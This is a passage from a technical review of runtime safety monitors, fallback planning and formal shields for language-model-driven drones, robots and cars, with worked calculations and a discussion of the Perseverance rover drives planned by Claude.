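s = −max over i of (e · eᵢ) ÷ (|e| |eᵢ|)

A scene identical to a stored one scores −1, and less familiar scenes score higher. In the main tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes would pass when compared with the others. About one normal scene in twenty therefore raises an alarm. Many unusual scenes are also harmless, so the system needs the slower judgement too.

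The fourth step uses model predictive control, a standard method in which a controller computes a path some seconds ahead, carries out the first command, and repeats the process. AESOP's controller computes several paths at once, one to the goal and one to each fallback. The fallback paths must be identical for the first *K* seconds, where *K* is the longest time the language model should need to answer. With a *K* of 1.5 seconds and a command every 0.1 seconds, the paths to a field and a car park share their first 15 commands. If the alarm comes and the answer takes 1.5 seconds, the drone will be where the paths divide and can still reach either place.

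In normal flight, the path to the goal must share only its first command with the fallback paths, so the drone can fly almost directly. After an alarm it usually slows and descends, because a slow drone can reach more places. Sinha and colleagues prove that if at least one fallback is available at the start, at least one always remains available, and the drone will reach the one the language model chooses before the planning horizon ends. The proof assumes that the language model's answer arrives within *K*, that the controller's model of the drone's motion is accurate, and that the drone can stay safely at a fallback site.

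### What accounting for the delay achieved

Sinha and colleagues compared three controllers in 500 simulated flights in which a danger appeared at a random moment. The first planned a fallback only after the language model had answered, and it reached the chosen site in 15% of flights. The second kept several fallbacks available but ignored the time the language model took to answer, so the chosen site was often out of reach by then, and it succeeded in 23% of flights. The third, AESOP, succeeded in all 500.

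The simulation met the proof's assumptions, so the perfect score confirms the proof more than it predicts performance in real flight. The comparison does show that keeping fallbacks available helps little if the controller doesn't allow for the delay.

On a real drone with a Jetson AGX Orin computer, the object detector took 25 milliseconds, the embedding 28 and the controller 23, so the fast part of the system could run about ten times a second. The slow part, GPT-3.5 Turbo on a remote server, took 3.1 seconds on average. Sinha and colleagues sent it 500 test queries and set *K* to 4.3 seconds, a limit that 95% of the answers met.

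The drone had to land on a red box. When another drone was already there, the first drone diverted to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. It pulled back from the red box as soon as the alarm came, before the language model had responded. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered an alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

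With the chosen *K*, about one answer in twenty would come too late for the guarantee to hold. Sinha and colleagues saw no late answers in their flights, and they leave what the drone should do after a late answer to future work. The controller's model of motion was also imperfect, since it left out the cushion of air that pushes a drone upwards near the ground.

The choice of language model was a compromise between speed and accuracy. In a written test about an air taxi, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended a fallback for 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 did better, recommending one for 89% and 10% respectively, but took 19 seconds on average in the drone's setup. A controller that waited for GPT-4 would have to keep every fallback available for at least that long.

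The fast check was better at detecting unusual scenarios. On the same written scenarios, the small embedding model classified 93% correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with written reasoning. The embedding model had the advantage of comparing each scenario with a record of normal scenes.

In simulated driving, with more objects in each scene, the small model's balanced accuracy was 0.82, and it took a model about 64 times larger to reach 0.95. The larger model takes 0.32 seconds on the Orin, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 metres in that time. Both accuracy figures depended on corrected lists of objects. With the object detector's own descriptions, the larger model's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%, partly because the detector had not been trained on simulator images. Another version embedded the camera image directly instead of using descriptions, but its false alarm rate rose from 5% to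 57% when the stored experience did not include the routes the car was driving.

### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

AESOP's engineers had to define the landing sites themselves. This is practical for a drone over a known area, but a machine that travels further needs new fallbacks as it goes. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that finds such fallbacks in the camera image. It relies on a separate runtime monitor to raise the alarm.

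While all is well, a vision-language model receives the image and a general description of a fallback, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". It marks suitable points in the image, and the system uses depth measurements to turn them into positions that the drone can fly to. Another model lists kinds of danger that the drone might meet, such as high temperature or being near a person. A text-embedding model then measures how close descriptions of ordinary, safe places come to each danger, and the system sets a threshold for each one. The hazard at a position *x* is

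hazard(x) = threshold − distance(what is near x, kind of danger)

A positive value means the surroundings resemble the danger more closely than safe places normally do. Suppose the threshold for "worker injury" is 0.60. A ladder at a distance of 0.70 gives −0.10, so a robot may pass it. A person on a ladder at a distance of 0.45 gives 0.15, so the robot must keep away, even if its safe data contain both people and ladders.

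After an alarm, the planner looks for a path to a stored goal that makes the worst hazard along the way as small as possible. If the worst hazard is still positive, it tries another goal. Ganai and colleagues timed each step on a small onboard computer, with some of the models running remotely:

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing points | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
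| List kinds of danger | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check positions for danger | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

If the drone started the first three steps only after the alarm and ran them one after another, even the fastest options would add 13.4 seconds. Preparing them in advance leaves a delay of about 1.3 seconds. Ganai and colleagues treat this as instantaneous, which is reasonable for a drone that can hover while it plans, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 18 metres in that time.

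Depending on its embedding model, the quick danger check was about as good as a slow reasoning model or much worse. Ganai and colleagues' main comparison included three embedding models. For a walking robot in a room under construction, the check had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with the best of them and 0.73 and 0.66 with the other two. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasoned about each description on the spot, scored 0.87. The embedding model that did best in this room was the weakest of the three on written scenes about boats and road vehicles, so engineers would have to test the choice for each machine and setting.

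A stored goal can also go out of date. A roof that was empty when the vision-language model found it may have people on it ten seconds later. The planner checks for danger again after the alarm, but only using what the object detector can recognise at that moment. Ganai and colleagues also treat dangerous areas as fixed circles and leave moving obstacles to future work.

### A deadline for the old plan

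A similar problem affects the plan a machine follows while it waits for an answer, because the machine made that plan before the reasoning began and the people around it have moved since. AESOP limits the wait by assuming a maximum answer time, but a language model on a robot's own computer may take most of a minute or fail to answer. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, sets a limit that doesn't depend on the language model. The old plan is safe to follow only until its staleness deadline, the last moment at which the robot can still switch to braking without coming too close to a wall or a person.

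The robot calculates the deadline by testing possible times *s* for starting to brake, from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of 0.2:

T_safe = the largest s for which, at every checked moment until the robot stops,

wall clearance − Δ ≥ φ and pedestrian clearance − Δ ≥ 0

Δ is how far the robot might stray from its predicted path. Pedestrian clearance is the gap between the robot and a disc around each person's predicted position, and the disc grows with time because predictions become less certain. φ is normally zero, but it is negative if the robot starts too close to a wall, so that the robot may move away as long as it gets no closer.

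For example, suppose braking after 2.0 seconds leaves a smallest pedestrian clearance of 0.50 metres, with a Δ of 0.20 metres. After 2.2 seconds, the clearance is 0.35 and Δ is 0.22, and after 2.4 seconds, the clearance is 0.20 and Δ is 0.24. Subtracting Δ from the clearance gives 0.30, 0.13 and −0.04 metres. If all later times fail as well, the deadline is 2.2 seconds, and the robot brakes then whether or not the language model has finished.

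Iqbal uses conformal prediction to set the sizes of the discs and Δ, based on the largest error in each simulated calibration run. If the discs are too small in at most 5% of new runs of the same kind, and Δ is too small in at most 5%, then both are large enough in at least 90%.

An answer that arrives before the deadline doesn't take effect immediately, because checking the new route takes time and the robot keeps moving. The controller schedules the switch a fixed time ahead, estimates the range of positions the robot could reach by then, and tests the new route from the corners of that range. If the test doesn't finish in time, or the route fails it, the old deadline still applies.

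### How much reasoning fits

Iqbal tested the method in 81,000 simulated missions in a building with 3-metre corridors and four pedestrians who never gave way. The language model, Qwen3-4B, had to interpret either a sign that closed a corridor or a delivery request that only implied the destination. With no time to reason, it caused a wrong decision in 25% of the sign missions and 37% of the deliveries. Full reasoning reduced these rates to 1% and 2%.

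Following the old plan until the deadline also saved time. With reasoning limited to 256 tokens on a desktop computer, this approach led to 64% fewer late arrivals in the sign missions than stopping as soon as the reasoning began.

On the Orin, the language model generated 10 tokens a second when it ran alone and 5.9 when the computer was also processing camera images. Under that load, immediate answers led to more wrong decisions than Iqbal's 5% limit allowed, and full reasoning made more than 10% of missions late. Limiting reasoning to 256 tokens for signs, and usually 640 for deliveries, avoided both problems. These limits apply to one building and one model, but engineers could use the same test to find workable limits for another robot before deploying it.

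Iqbal also ran 600 missions in which the Orin controlled a simulated robot in real time. When the computer was idle, the reasoning took about 26 seconds for signs and 54 seconds for deliveries. Under load, it took about 45 seconds for signs and 93 seconds for deliveries. Because every deadline is within 10 seconds, the robot must have stood still for most of that time. It also stopped more often than in the replayed missions, because the timed check rejected two to seven times as many new routes.

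### When stopping is dangerous

Iqbal's robot never hit a wall or a person while moving, but pedestrians walked into it after it stopped in 23% of the main simulated missions and 32% of the real-time ones. Iqbal's safety check ends once the robot is at rest, so these contacts do not count as failures. Real people would usually walk around a stationary robot, and a collision with one in a corridor may do little harm, but using the same fallback on a road could kill someone.

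Suppose a car brakes to a stop from 50 km/h while another follows at the same speed, one second (about 14 metres) behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a little over 30 km/h. If the first car braked because of a false alarm, its monitor caused the crash. A car that stops on a level crossing or just past a blind bend also remains in danger.

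A drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air. Hovering drains the battery and requires the drone to know its position, and landing requires clear ground. Ganai and colleagues give the example of a language model that tells a drone to avoid a fire engine by landing in a car park, where it might hit people. The right fallback depends on the scene, which is a reason to have a language model help choose it, as long as the machine can wait for the answer.

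A milder first response, such as slowing down, can give the monitor that time and does little harm if the alarm is false. Sinha and colleagues compare AESOP's behaviour to that of a driver who eases off the accelerator when something looks odd. At 30 km/h, the car in the first example would need only 8.3 metres for braking and the other stages. With a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, its monitor would have 2.6 seconds instead of 0.7, which is still too short for a median DeepSeek verdict. This helps only if the car has slowed down before the pedestrian steps out, so the first alarm has to come from something visible earlier, such as an unfamiliar scene.

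For a car in traffic, the safest place to stop is often the hard shoulder. Ganai and colleagues mention vacant road shoulders as a possible goal for FORTRESS, but the system can only aim for fixed places, and they leave merging into moving traffic to future work. Pulling over also takes much longer than braking, because the car has to find a gap, change lanes and check that the shoulder is empty. Throughout the manoeuvre, it may be relying on the same cameras and perception software that caused the alarm.

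## Which checks must stand outside the planner?

If a mistake based on camera data sets off an alarm, a car that uses the same cameras to pull over may repeat the mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats two parts of a system that should back each other up. If a monitor shares the planner's camera, model or training data, a fault in what they share can put the same error into both the plan and the check.

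### A clear lane that isn't there

Suppose a car is catching up with slow traffic. A white lorry has stopped in the lane to the left, but low sun washes it out of the camera images. The planner writes "change to the left lane because it is clear" and generates a path into that lane. Of 20 sampled paths, 19 do the same. The monitors described so far would probably give these results:

| Check | Evidence it uses | Result |
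|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | The planner's own outputs | Pass: 19 of 20 agree |
| Second language model that reads the trace | The text | Pass: nothing in it is contradictory |
| Comparison of reasoning and motion | The text, the path and a lane map | Pass: the path enters the left lane |
| Probe on the activations | The planner's internal state | Pass, unless the glare makes the activations unusual |
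| Vision-language model that looks for obstacles | The same camera images | Probably a pass |
| Test of the path against lidar | Laser distance measurements | Alarm: the path runs through an object |

The lidar check works because camera glare has little effect on a laser's measurements. It doesn't have to identify the lorry or interpret the sentence. The planner's initial mistake is realistic, since in Yu and colleagues' benchmark Alpamayo 1.5 often made unsupported claims about the scene.

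A simple calculation shows how much a shared fault costs. Let *p* be the rate at which the planner misses a hazard, *c* the share of those misses whose cause also blinds the monitor, and *m* the monitor's miss rate in the remaining cases:

P(both miss) = p × [c + (1 − c)·m]

If the planner misses 1 hazard in 1,000 (*p*) and the monitor misses 1 in 100 (*m*), and their failures are fully independent, both will miss 1 hazard in 100,000. If a tenth of the planner's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor miss, both will miss about 1 in 9,200. Making the monitor ten times better at the remaining cases only improves this to about 1 in 9,900, so removing the shared cause would help far more.

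A monitor bought from another company may still share the planner's blind spots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most vision-language-action models inherit an image encoder, typically CLIP or SigLIP, that someone else trained on web data, and that robot training usually changes it little or not at all. A monitor built on the same encoder could overlook a lorry that the planner also missed. The survey doesn't compare the mistakes of planners and monitors, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

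Different sensors are a better source of independence. Waymo uses lidar to measure shape, cameras to read signs and traffic lights, and radar to track speed, including in rain, fog and dust. But the check has to receive this data without it first passing through the planner's model. Waymo does not say how far its validation layer meets this condition.

### A backup that takes over

Runtime assurance is the standard way to guarantee safety when nobody can verify the main controller. It adds an independent monitor and a simple, verified backup controller. The planner controls the machine as long as the machine is in a safe region, the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. At every tick, the monitor checks whether the planner's next action could take the machine out of that region, and if so, the backup takes over.

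A machine that starts in the safe region never leaves it, whatever the planner outputs. At each tick, it either carries out an action that keeps it there or hands control to the backup, which also keeps it there.

For example, a warehouse robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs up to 1 metre to stop. It can travel another 0.2 metres in the 0.1 seconds between monitor checks, and its distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, so the backup has to start braking once the measured distance to an obstacle falls below 1.3 metres.

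Engineers have to verify every part of this calculation. The brakes must deliver 2 metres per second squared even on a wet floor, the monitor must finish within its tick, the switch must work, and the sensor's error must stay within 0.1 metres. They also have to show that stopping is safe where the robot works. For a car it often isn't, as the last section described. They don't have to verify the language model, its reasoning trace or its confidence, and they can retrain the model without redoing the proof. With a bad planner, the robot would still perform poorly, because the backup would keep interrupting it.

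The sensor's error is often the hardest part to verify. *KEPT* (2026), a paper on navigation in enclosed spaces with poor sensing, states the condition for a robot that relies on a map:

true clearance ≥ clearance on the map − λ > required clearance

Here λ is a limit on the map's error. If the map shows 1.3 metres of free space, λ is 0.2 and the robot needs 1 metre, the true clearance is at least 1.1 metres and the robot may go there. If dust hides a pipe and the map is wrong by half a metre, the true clearance is only 0.8 metres, but the calculation still gives 1.1. *KEPT* sets λ statistically, so that errors exceed it no more often than a chosen rate, which means the calculated clearance can still sometimes be wrong. The bound also applies only to the centre of a map cell, so covering the robot's exact position requires an extra margin that depends on the cell size, here 8.7 centimetres.

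### From a rule to a shield

Braking is a crude response when a slower or steadier movement would do. A shield is a program that lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with permitted alternatives. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, built one for a simulated four-legged robot that a language model controls. They turn a rule into a shield as follows:

1. A person states the rule in words, such as "on slippery ground, keep the speed at level 3 or below".
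2. The engineers encode every action in 17 bits, which cover the feet on the ground now and next, the gait, one of 16 speed levels, turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits encode the surroundings, including the terrain, slope, distance to obstacles, wind and battery level.
3. They write the rule in temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and the arrow means "if, then":

   G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

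4. Before the robot moves, software treats the rules as a game. The surroundings may produce any allowed sequence of readings, and the shield wins if it always has a permitted reply. The software saves the winning replies in a table.
5. At each step, the shield looks up the planner's action and the current readings in the table. It passes the action on if it is safe and otherwise substitutes one that is.

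If the planner commands the robot to gallop quickly over slippery ground, the shield might make it trot at a lower speed instead. The shield also tracks past events so that it can apply rules such as stopping when the robot has been slipping for several steps.

Solving the game in advance exposes conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule makes the robot stand still in strong wind and another makes it keep moving on soft ground. In strong wind on soft ground, no action satisfies both rules, so the software finds that no shield exists for them. The proof also depends on the game's assumptions about the world. In one of Rodríguez and Sánchez's examples, the slope changes by at most two levels per step, so the proof would not cover a robot that walked off a kerb.

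Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each for every source of commands, on four versions of the robot:

| Source of commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, given explanations of each correction | 356 | 0 |

The zero violations are expected, because the simulator gives the shield correct readings and the violations counted are breaches of the rules it enforces. They show that the software works as designed, but not that a real robot would stay upright. In a further test with odd commands such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", the paper reports how often the robot became unstable without the shield, but not how often it did with the shield.

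In the same test, the shield cut the robot's average speed by 35% and intervened at a rate of 7%. If that rate is a share of all steps, the shield changed about 90 actions for every violation counted without it. One violation may last many steps, but some of those changes may have been unnecessary. The lookup took about 0.1 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond control cycle. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated each command into bits in 3.6 milliseconds. That is implausibly fast for a new call to a model of that size, so the timing of the full loop needs confirmation.

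Giving the planner explanations of the corrections reduced its unsafe commands by about a third but did not eliminate them. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore treat the explanations as a way to reduce interruptions and rely on the shield for safety.

### Whole plans, single steps and safe distances

Safety Chip, an earlier system by Yang and colleagues, also uses temporal logic to constrain a robot's language-model planner. In *SafePilot*, Xu, Liu and Kong (2026) object to its checking each step as the planner produces it. If a step breaks a rule, the planner continues from the last accepted state, which may be a dead end. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cloth from the bathroom and clean the kitchen, and a rule forbids it to enter the kitchen after the bathroom. The check allows the robot to go to the bathroom first, but then it can't clean the kitchen without breaking the rule.

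SafePilot checks the whole plan before the robot moves and returns a faulty plan to the language model with an explanation. It uses temporal logic for the order of events and first-order logic for facts about objects, such as whether a gripper is empty. In one example, a driver has to visit cities C and D before going to G. GPT-4o's first route had five steps and reached G without passing through D. SafePilot's checker identified the broken rule, and the next route, which had 11 steps, passed.

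SafePilot produced more valid plans than three simplified versions of itself on 50 block-stacking and 50 navigation problems, but its success rate on block-stacking fell as the number of blocks rose. Xu, Liu and Kong did not test Safety Chip, so they have no measurements to support their objection to it. SafePilot can also fail to return any plan, which is harmless before the robot sets off but means it can't be relied on to protect a robot that is already moving.

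In both approaches, someone has to get the formula right. A language model drafts SafePilot's formulas and a person confirms them. The one for the city rule is

G(¬g U (c ∧ d))

where *g*, *c* and *d* mean that the driver has already been to G, C and D, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". If someone took the letters to mean that the driver is in those cities now, no route could ever pass, because nobody can be in C and D at once. Even under the right reading, the formula makes the driver visit C and D on a trip that never goes to G, which the English rule does not require. The difference is harmless here because every valid trip ends at G. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general problem: language models tend to produce formulas with correct grammar and the wrong meaning.

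For cars, a common alternative is a kinematic envelope, a limit on distance and speed that follows from how vehicles move. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its minimum gap behind another car assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as possible, while the car behind accelerates until it reacts and then brakes more gently:

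gap = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b) − u² ÷ (2·B)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* that of the car ahead, ρ is the response time, *a* is the largest acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking the car behind guarantees, and *B* is the hardest braking of the car ahead. With both cars at 50 km/h, ρ = 0.5 seconds, and *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 25 metres. Raising *b* to 6 reduces it to 15 metres. The formula is exact, but someone has to choose the numbers, and a car that assumes *b* = 6 on an icy road has no guarantee.

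A car that follows RSS should not cause a crash, but another driver can still hit it. The monitor needs only positions and speeds, so it can run on sensors that the planner doesn't use. It would have blocked the move into the lorry's lane if its own sensors had detected the lorry.

| Guard | What it checks | When | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTap | Each action, with all possible later readings in view | While the robot moves | Substitutes a permitted action |
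| Safety Chip | Each step of the plan | As the planner proposes it | The planner continues from the last accepted state |
| SafePilot | The whole plan | Before the robot moves | The planner starts again with an explanation |
| RSS | Gaps to other road users | While the car moves | The car brakes or steers until the gap is safe again |

### What rules miss

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues for external checks because nobody can verify a language model's internal reasoning, but a monitor can observe the machine's actions and check them against formal rules. In this proposal, language models may draft rules and predict what happens next, but enforcement must stay formal, and the monitor discards unreliable predictions. The paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* also objects to using one unreliable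 language model to check another, and replaces the checking model with a deterministic logic program.

Supporters of learned monitors can reply that people can only write rules for hazards they have thought of. A distance rule treats a ball rolling into the road as a small object that will soon be gone, while a good driver expects a child to follow. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a trade-off between how much a guard covers and how strongly it enforces its limits. Their systems supervise conversation, in settings such as autism therapy at home, where "do not escalate conflict" has no obvious formula. They offer no absolute guarantees, partly because a system can't determine its own state with certainty.

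That uncertainty affects formal rules too. SafeTap's speed limit applies only if something has classified the ground as slippery. If the classifier mistakes ice for flat ground, the shield will let the robot run at full speed, and the proof will still be valid. A shield that gets its terrain label from the planner's own vision model is therefore nominally outside the planner but still depends on it. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave uncertain perception to future work.

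Sinha and colleagues' drone system, AESOP, uses both kinds of check. Its proof covered the flight to safety but not the decision to begin that flight. A language model made that decision, and it missed some of the dangers in a written test.

This suggests that where engineers can define a harm by position, speed or force, such as a collision or a fall from a ledge, the final check should be outside the planner and have its own sensors. Hazards that depend on meaning need a learned monitor, because nothing else can detect most of them. That monitor should only be able to add restrictions. It may slow the car because of a ball, but it should not let the car ignore the safe gap when it classifies the object ahead as a plastic bag. As a result, the car will sometimes brake unnecessarily for plastic bags.

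### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Claude planned the routes on Earth, so it was not a real-time planner, but they went through independent checks before the drives, and the rover made its own checks on the way.

NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the drive was prepared. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a path with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables.

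Engineers also checked the routes. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they needed to make only minor changes after Claude had criticised and revised its own waypoints. In one case, ground-level photographs that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. Claude could not have made up for the missing photographs with more self-criticism. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* explains that for the second drive, human drivers also set the opening stretch from the rover's own images, and the rover's self-driving software could choose routes only inside marked "keep-in zones".

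During that drive, the rover built a height map from its own data and compared possible paths as it went. NASA JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) shows the same software on an earlier drive, testing paths 6 metres long and rejecting those where a wheel could drop more than 35 centimetres or the ground could come too close to the rover's belly. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the method planned for these tests. It estimates the lowest and highest point each wheel could reach and assumes the worst combination. Provided the height map is right, the method should not approve an unsafe path, though it may reject a safe one.

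This arrangement also allows the planner to use a learned model. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) describes an experiment in which a learned model helped rank the possible paths, while the worst-case test still decided which were safe. A poor ranking would waste the rover's time but would not change the safety test.

A boulder too small to see from orbit could still appear in the height map, because the map comes from a different camera in a different place. Neither NASA nor Anthropic reports how many errors each check caught, so the two successful drives don't show how often this happened. The conditions were also much easier than in traffic. The second drive covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, and a rover can usually stop safely partway through its route.

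Height maps also miss some hazards. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a slope on the crater rim that looked like ground the rovers had crossed before but was so loose that wheel slip ended many drives early. The rover measures slip by tracking features in successive images, which checks its actual progress independently of the planned route. On one 75-metre stretch, however, the ground was so featureless that the tracking failed 34 times, 42% of all such failures in the mission, and two drives stopped. For the next drive, the human drivers switched off the usual alarm and required the tracking to succeed only once every 20 metres. They had two reasons that the rover's software could not have supplied: the ground there was firm, and the rover's design lets it free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

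## How much evidence would show that a monitor works?

Studies of monitors count errors, unlike the published accounts of the Mars drives, but they usually use small test sets where failures are far more common than in normal operation. For example, among plans with sound reasoning, the best consistency monitor from Yu and colleagues flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. These results are encouraging, but they support only modest claims about how the monitor would perform in a car on the road.

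### Seven out of nine

The monitor caught seven of nine unsafe plans, or 78%, but a much worse or much better monitor could have produced the same result. A monitor that catches 40% of unsafe plans in the long run would catch at least seven of nine in about one test in 40, and one that catches 97% would catch seven or fewer about as rarely. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 40% to 97%. The same monitor flagged seven of the 15 extra unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, which gives an interval of 21% to 73%.

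Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures takes a much larger test. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of catching *n* independent failures in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To rule out such a monitor with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

The monitor must therefore catch 299 failures without a miss. If it misses one, the test needs 473 failures in total. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the test needs about 3,000 failures with no miss.

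That many failures are hard to collect. At the benchmark's rate of nine unsafe plans in 100, finding 299 would take about 3,300 labelled examples. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe, it would take about three million.

### Two false alarms a second

The monitor raised 18 false alarms on 91 safe plans, a rate of 19.8%. At ten plans a second, that would mean about two false alarms a second. The benchmark doesn't represent typical driving, so the real rate could be very different. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate about 7,000 times lower, or one in every 36,000 safe plans.

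As with the household robot's pick-ups, precision depends on how rare failures are. With *p* as the share of plans that are unsafe, *r* as the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* as its false-alarm rate on safe plans,

precision = r·p ÷ [r·p + f·(1 − p)]

If *r* and *f* stay at the benchmark's values, precision falls as follows:

| Unsafe plans | Alarms that are correct | False alarms per correct alarm |
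|---|---|---|
| 9 in 100 (the benchmark) | 28% | 2.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8% | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 254 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 2,543 |

Catching every unsafe plan would hardly help. In the last row, it would raise precision only from 0.04% to 0.05%.

### How much risk a monitor could remove

Suppose a monitor catches a share *r* of unsafe plans, and a share *s* of those alarms leads to a safe response in time. Then

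share of unsafe plans still carried out = 1 − r·s

If the monitor detects seven ninths of dangerous plans (*r* = 7/9) and every response succeeds, two ninths are still carried out, which is a 4.5-fold reduction. A planner that carried out a dangerous plan every 100 hours without the monitor would do so every 450 hours with it. If one response in five fails or comes too late, the reduction is only 2.6-fold. The small sample also makes the size of the reduction uncertain, since detection rates of 40% and 97% correspond to reductions of 1.7-fold and about 36-fold.

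The 4.5-fold figure also leaves out the eight unsafe plans with unreliable reasoning. If the monitor caught none of them, it would catch only seven of 17 unsafe plans, a reduction of at most 1.7-fold.

False alarms can add risk. If one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, the monitor raises about 2,500 false alarms for each correct one, so it makes the car safer only if a needless response does less than 1/2,500 of the harm that a correct response prevents. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but braking hard in traffic probably would not.

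### When acting on an alarm costs more than it saves

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for two VLAs that control a simulated robot arm. They saved the simulation's state every eight or ten steps, then resumed the run from each saved state in different ways. In one branch, the robot carried on. In another, it froze, sometimes lowered the arm and opened the gripper, pulled back, and tried again. One of the VLAs failed in 66 runs. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of these contained a moment from which carrying on was likely enough to succeed. Adding the recovery movement as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have met that standard, however early the alarm came.

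The simplest response is to stop, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which this is still worthwhile. In simplified form, it is

break-even rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × r × (saving per correct alarm) ÷ (cost per false alarm)

For the same VLA, 13.7% of runs failed. A basic monitor, which raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for a while, caught 87.9% of them. A correct alarm saved 87 steps, which the researchers valued at 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start over on a task that it would have finished. This gives

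0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 ÷ 1.24 = 0.010

The monitor would therefore have been worth using only if it raised false alarms on at most 1% of good runs. It raised them on 7.25%, so never intervening would have been better. A rule that stopped any run still going at step 168 also did better than the monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%.

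Across several monitors and test sets, the usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed a monitor to be better than never intervening. One problem was that thresholds did not carry over to new tasks. A probe similar to SAFE, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, gave false alarms on 26.5% of good runs.

These losses include only time and resets, and every failure in the study was a run that reached its time limit. If a failure could break something or hurt someone, a correct alarm would be worth much more, and more false alarms would be acceptable. Monitoring was also worthwhile in some tests with a deliberately weakened VLA that failed more often.

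### Monitors in the control loop

Yu and colleagues tested their monitors on recordings, in which an alarm has no effect on what happens next. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports what happened when checks could reject a simulated car's plans. The planner was a conventional neural network, and the routes included unusual hazards. The developers added their components one at a time:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
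|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based checks and a cautious fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected information about the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The rule-based checks cut collisions by a factor of 4.7, but the car completed fewer routes because it often had no alternative to a rejected plan. In the last version, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, and the rules check it before the car moves. This got the car past more obstacles but nearly tripled collisions compared with the previous version. Choosing a recovery manoeuvre also takes seconds, which a car in traffic may not have.

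The developers also tested six other runtime methods on 160 routes. The planner alone completed 102 routes successfully, and adding any of the six methods reduced that to between 74 and 98. One method, which completed 78, was an adaptation of AESOP, which had reached its chosen landing site in all 500 simulated drone flights. The comparison doesn't report collisions, so some of these methods may still have made the car safer, and AESOP's inventors might have adapted it better.

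Results for robot arms are more encouraging. In *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts what the cameras should show if the planned movements work, and a lasting mismatch triggers a new plan. In simulated kitchens, the robot succeeded in 36.1% of tasks, compared with 27.6% when it replanned about equally often at fixed intervals. Replanning at fixed intervals is a good control because it separates the value of the alarms from the value of replanning. Better timing accounted for 3.9 of the 8.5 percentage points, and the rest came from a better way of rewriting plans and a memory of earlier steps. The method guarantees a limit on the chance of a needless alarm in a good run, but the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures or anything after the robot first changes its plan.

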